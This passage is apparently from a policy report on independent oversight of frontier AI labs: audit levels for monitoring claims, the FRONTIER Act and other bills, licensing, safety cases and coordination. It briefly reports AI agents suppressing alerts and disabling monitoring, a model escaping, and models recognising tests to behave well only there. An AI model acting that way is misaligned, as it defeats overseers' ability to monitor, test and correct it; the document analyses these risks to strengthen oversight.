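The cases suggest that people outside a laboratory's management need to be able to do five things. They need to see evidence that the company doesn't publish, including evidence about models it doesn't plan to sell. They need to judge that evidence without depending on the company, which is hard for an evaluator who wants to be invited back. Their findings have to reach the public, which received only a summary of METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's monitoring. They need the power to compel corrections, because OpenAI restarted its hacking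 tests in July after two days of repairs that turned out to be inadequate. They also need the power to stop the work if a problem can't be fixed before it becomes dangerous.

| Function | Who could hold it | How to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| See non-public evidence | Auditors with a legal right of access; government testers for secret subjects such as weapons | A levy on developers for auditors, taxes for government testers |
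| Judge it independently | Licensed auditors, under a public body that can withdraw the licence | The same levy, with the public body assigning the auditors |
| Publish the findings | The auditor, with an official to settle disputes over redactions | Part of the cost of the audit |
| Compel correction | A regulator, with appeal to a court | Taxes or registration fees |
| Stop work | A regulator, with the company's own safety committee as a first line | Taxes, so that its budget doesn't depend on how many projects it approves |

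Who pays the auditor matters most for independent judgement. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can reward leniency with more work. Under a levy, every frontier developer would pay into a common fund, and a public body would decide who audits whom. The fund would be small. If ten companies each needed $5 million of auditing a year, it would need $50 million, about half of INPO's budget in 2010.

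A single agency could hold all five powers, but engineers would be less frank with someone who could shut down their project immediately. The agency would also have to judge whether the corrections it designed had worked. The disadvantage of separate bodies is that they have to pass evidence to each other, so the law needs to set short deadlines for doing so.

### One claim at four levels of audit

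Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for the first two functions, a system of audits. They think the auditor should look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. A company may guard its public model well but have a riskier internal model or poorly protected model weights. Staff may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, and components that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

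The table applies Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance to a hypothetical company's claim that "our monitors cover all internal use". It also gives their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor could conclude | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's description is consistent, and the monitor works on the system tested | Other internal systems may have no monitor |
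| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The monitor covered the internal sessions in a sample | A whole project could be missing from the records |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Computing records reveal no unmonitored use above an agreed size | Somebody could have tampered with the records |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The claim holds even if the company has tried to cheat | Only through methods of evasion that nobody knows about |

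At the first level, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At the second, the auditor can interview staff and sample the logs. If 1% of sessions had no monitoring, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample therefore gives roughly 95% confidence that the monitor covers at least 99% of sessions. But the company claimed to cover all of them, and if it left 2,000 of a million sessions a year unmonitored, it would still have about a 55% chance of passing. The auditor also can't sample sessions that the company didn't record.

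At the third level, the auditor starts with the hardware. If the company's data centres supplied 10 million chip-hours in a week, and records of monitored work account for 9.7 million, the company has to explain the other 300,000. This would make it much harder to forget, or hide, a large project. The check still depends on the records not being falsified and on at least one competent, honest auditor.

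The fourth level has to work even if a company is trying to deceive its auditors, and much of what it needs doesn't exist yet at this scale. Chips would have to produce proof of what they had been running. Company-wide logs would have to reveal any tampering, using software that outsiders could inspect and mathematically verify. Several independently chosen teams would make surprise inspections and destroy some chips to look for hidden changes. Governments would probably have to take part. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

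The fourth level may be necessary even for an honest company. Brundage and colleagues designed it mainly to catch deception by people, but OpenAI has reported that its own agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a model alters the records, managers could unknowingly give a third-level auditor false evidence.

Even a perfect audit of this claim would not have prevented the mistake of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm. An auditor therefore also has to evaluate how people respond to alarms, which requires a standard for a good response.

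Standards are still scarce. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped start to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use. OpenAI also wants a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, linked to similar institutions abroad that could accept each other's evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

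### The FRONTIER Act

The best-developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

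Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. This would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which only checks whether a company follows the framework it wrote.

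The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test, which economists would find sensible, lets the permitted risk grow with the value of the model. A model worth $2 billion to society would pass with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion in harm, and one worth $20 billion would pass with a 10% chance of the same disaster. The harm may also fall on people who don't get the benefits.

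The rules on publication are strong. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. Within 14 days the company must explain how it will make the recommended corrections, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the plan is good enough. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and officials can have excessive redactions reviewed.

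The July text is weaker on compulsion, because it includes fines for a company that doesn't answer the recommendations but doesn't expressly require the company to carry them out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November that would let federal officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards.

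The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

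The bill might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the state laws, it would require companies to report loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI discovered a break-in on 5 July and would probably have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack. But the attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so the Secretary might have had no grounds to stop the test. The Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment, but that would not have stopped the test. A regulator needs a power between advice and an emergency shutdown, such as the power to keep one test suspended until the company has repaired its test environment.

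### Other federal bills and their prospects

| Proposal | Who is covered | Power to stop work | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use | In committee; revised text not published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee |
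| National AI Charter Act | AI companies, with extra approval for those worth $1 billion or more | Federal inspectors can order emergency shutdowns | A proposed framework |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. Either limit would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face.

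The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state law. The July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and this ban has no end date. The draft it was based on would have overridden state rules for three years, which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state law made it harmful overall.

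The bill would let states keep enforcing general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive. Trahan's November outline would go further by preserving any state law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether this would leave companies with the patchwork they have now. It would, although the patchwork has been fairly manageable so far.

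In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January has to start again. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democrats' new House majority at 259 seats or more, but the party would still need Republican votes to override a veto.

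### Licences and compulsory safety cases

Emergency powers and licensing differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it for long, whereas under licensing the company has to show that its model is safe enough before going ahead. The difference matters most when test results are ambiguous, as they were in Anthropic's biology tests. A model that nobody can show to be either dangerous or safe enough goes ahead under an emergency power but has to wait under licensing.

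The better rule depends on the cost of each mistake. If a month's delay costs society $1 billion in lost benefits but would prevent a possible $100 billion accident, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of the accident is above 1%. A regulator may be unable to prove that the chance is that high, which is the best argument for licensing the most dangerous work. For models that could do only $1 billion of damage, the same delay would never be worthwhile, so requiring a licence for every model would be a mistake.

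A licence for release lets officials examine the finished model, but it comes too late to prevent accidents during testing. Officials could step in early enough by licensing training instead, but they would have no model to examine. They would have to judge the company's security, its test environments and its plans for responding to alarms, which is closer to licensing a nuclear operator than to approving a drug.

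Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license companies through federal charters, renewed every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and Congress would have to approve a charter for any company worth $1 billion or more. That last requirement looks unworkable because Congress moves too slowly to be deciding on individual companies. Saxena reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by September and none had reached the House floor.

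A safety case could make a training licence more practical. OpenAI already uses safety cases to decide whether its frontier training can continue, and in September 2026 it proposed requiring them. The requirement would be useful only if someone outside the company could reject a case and training stopped when a case failed.

A good safety case also lists the assumptions it depends on, for example that agents in training can't reach the internet, that a monitor covers every session and that staff can stop the run within an hour. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption fails. If the law applied the same rule to safety cases, a single unauthorised connection would suspend the run without anyone first having to prove that a catastrophe was likely. OpenAI stopped its frontier training after a model got out in September, but it could have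 chosen to continue.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and usually knows much more than the reader. The case may leave out an assumption that nobody has noticed, and clear, well-organised writing can make the gap harder to spot. Making safety cases compulsory would mostly add paperwork if nobody checked them. Outsiders would verify most or all of a safety case at the second level of audit, and would check every important part directly at the third.

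### Coordinating the pace

If one company stops and its rivals continue, the danger may only move. A letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's essay that September therefore called for companies and governments to coordinate how fast they advance. Such agreements vary a lot in how easily anyone could check them:

| Agreement | What somebody would have to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
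| Delay public releases | Whether the model is on sale | Easy, apart from private sales |
| Wait before using a new model to develop its successor | How staff and agents use it inside the company | Hard |
| Limit the size of training runs | Where the company's computing power went | Hard, but easier for the largest runs |
| Apply the same limits in the United States and China | The same, in a country that may be trying to cheat | Not yet possible with high confidence |

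The delay of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested is in the second row. A company could break it through ordinary work. The agreement would need a precise rule for whether the new model is developing its successor when, for example, an engineer asks it to fix an error in some training code. An auditor would need internal logs and computing accounts to see whether staff were following the agreement.

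Anthropic has promised to match rivals' safety measures in some situations, but it often doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Verification would also solve this problem. An auditor with access to every company could tell each one whether the others were keeping the agreement, without revealing how their models work. Competitors who jointly delay their products may break competition law, so a government would probably have to authorise the agreement.

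In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel needs little verification, because a warning can be useful even if the two sides distrust each other, but it can't reveal an incident that one side hides. A binding limit on training would be much harder to verify. Brundage and colleagues think that checking an agreement between the two countries may require the highest level of assurance they define. If so, the countries would have to wait for technology that doesn't exist yet or accept a greater risk of cheating.

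### When binding control should start

People who want voluntary work now and binding rules later need a way to decide when the rules should start. The obvious trigger is a dangerous ability, such as being able to attack well-defended networks without help. But if the company runs the test for that ability, any fault in the test is also a fault in the trigger. Suppose the law applies once a model misbehaves in 5% of tests. A model that misbehaves in 20% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, will score only 4%, so the law won't apply even though the real rate is four times the limit. Models that are better at recognising tests would make the trigger even less sensitive, so it could become least reliable when the law is most needed. The company can also choose easier tests or stop testing early.

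Computing power avoids this problem as a trigger and is easier to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

Revenue and spending are also easy to audit, but the FRONTIER Act's larger duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A company could spend $20 billion on models for its own research, sell almost nothing and avoid the independent assessment. It would be safer to apply these duties to developers that meet either test, at least at the highest levels of spending.

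An accident is much stronger evidence than a test, but it comes after somebody has been hurt. Near misses come sooner, but a company that reports its own has some reason to mislabel them. The simplest trigger is a date. For example, a law could take effect on 1 January 2028 unless Congress votes to postpone it. The date might be wrong, but no laboratory could influence it by running a weaker test.

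Different powers should probably have different triggers. Access for auditors, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers can start immediately, because they impose little burden and produce the evidence needed for later decisions. More burdensome powers, such as licences for training, could start when any one of several triggers is met, but the institution has to exist by then. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verification organisations, and the largest companies would have to hire such an organisation within a year of the first suitable licence being issued. The first report could come about two years after the law passed.

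### Capture, scarce experts and leaks

A regulator can end up serving the industry it regulates. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and Rebecca Kern, a reporter at the Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law modelled on those laws would therefore meet less resistance from the industry. OpenAI is also helping to found the body that will write assessment criteria. These companies know more about frontier models than almost anybody else, so a regulator that ignored them would write worse rules. But they could also easily favour rules they already meet.

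The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the industry, and the government's audit office would report on that independence every year. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and laboratories. The bill's treatment of negligence is less reassuring. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, hardly anyone would take the job, since one mistake could bankrupt a small nonprofit. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence, so the government has to be willing to revoke licences.

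There may also be too few people who can do this work. If each of ten companies needed a team of 20, about the size of an INPO inspection team, the auditors would need 200 specialists. That isn't many for a whole industry, but laboratories want the same people and can pay them far more. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors hire subcontractors in subjects such as biology and security, and automating the routine checks. INPO's members paid for competitive salaries there, and a levy could do the same for AI auditors.

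A shortage of qualified verification organisations would do more damage under the FRONTIER Act than it needs to, because the largest companies must hire one only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on work. If no organisation qualified, or an unsympathetic Under Secretary licensed none, those companies would never need an independent assessment. The law could instead have government testers do the work until private ones were ready.

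Every auditor also creates another way for secrets to leak. The most damaging leak would be of model weights, which a thief could run without any of the company's safeguards. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises and divide up the material so that none of them sees all of it. Some tests can also run in a sealed computing environment, so that neither side sees what the other wants to protect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

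The risk that outside auditors or government offices will leak secrets should be compared with the security that laboratories have now. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor who finds weak security may prevent a larger theft. Keeping fewer copies of unredacted reports in government offices may still be sensible.

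### Delay, large companies and the power of the state

Holding back a safe model does harm. It can delay a medicine the model might have helped discover, or let a criminal find a security flaw that the model might have found first. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for an accident they allowed but rarely notices the benefits they postponed. Deadlines help limit the delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days and prove that the evidence supports the order. Even so, a mistaken order could last 45 days, which is a long time for companies that release new models every few months.

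Regulation can also protect companies that are already large. A $5 million audit would take a quarter of the annual revenue of a startup that earns $20 million, but it would barely affect a company that earns billions. The bill handles this reasonably well by requiring the expensive assessments only from the largest developers. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, worries more about inconsistent state rules, which he says burden small businesses most.

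A licence would be harder to make fair because established companies would have lawyers, years of records and political contacts in Washington that a new company would lack. Jayapal's charter would require approval from Congress, which would favour companies with lobbyists. But it would also make companies choose between owning AI systems and owning the computers that run them, which would break up some of the most powerful firms.

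The danger of giving this power to the state is more serious. The Secretary of Commerce serves the president and could use an emergency order to punish a company that had offended him, or refuse to issue one against a company he favored. Politicians already take a close interest in who runs AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive in November 2026 after President Trump lobbied it directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who holds most of the technical responsibility, but could ignore the advice. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

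The bill does limit this power. Orders expire, the Secretary has to send them to Congress within three days, and final orders become public. These orders would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could leave companies better protected than they are now from improvised government pressure. An independent commission with members from both parties would be safer still, but it might take too long to act in an emergency. To avoid that delay, a single official could issue a short-term first order and the commission could decide whether to extend it.

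None of these limits helps if the Secretary does nothing. The verification organisation would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but the Secretary wouldn't have to act on it. Publishing a version of the referral after a few weeks would at least let voters and Congress see that somebody had warned the government.

### Rivals outside the regime

A strict American law would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model. If the law slowed American companies enough, it could put the least careful developer in the lead. Politicians seem to find this objection the most persuasive, and it is a good one when the American lead is short and the rules cause long delays.

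How much a safety rule would reduce a country's lead in AI depends on the rule. An audit that runs while a company works delays it very little, and protecting model weights helps to preserve a lead, because stealing a model is much quicker than building one. But a country that alone imposed a long pause in training would give up some of its lead. To justify the pause, it would need either a large advantage or strong evidence that continuing was more dangerous than falling behind.

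Models with freely downloadable weights are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and concentrate on models whose weights companies keep private. The Secretary could order a developer to stop offering a model, but thousands of people, many of them abroad, might already have copies. Intervention is therefore most useful before release, and an emergency power that can be used only when danger is imminent will often come too late.
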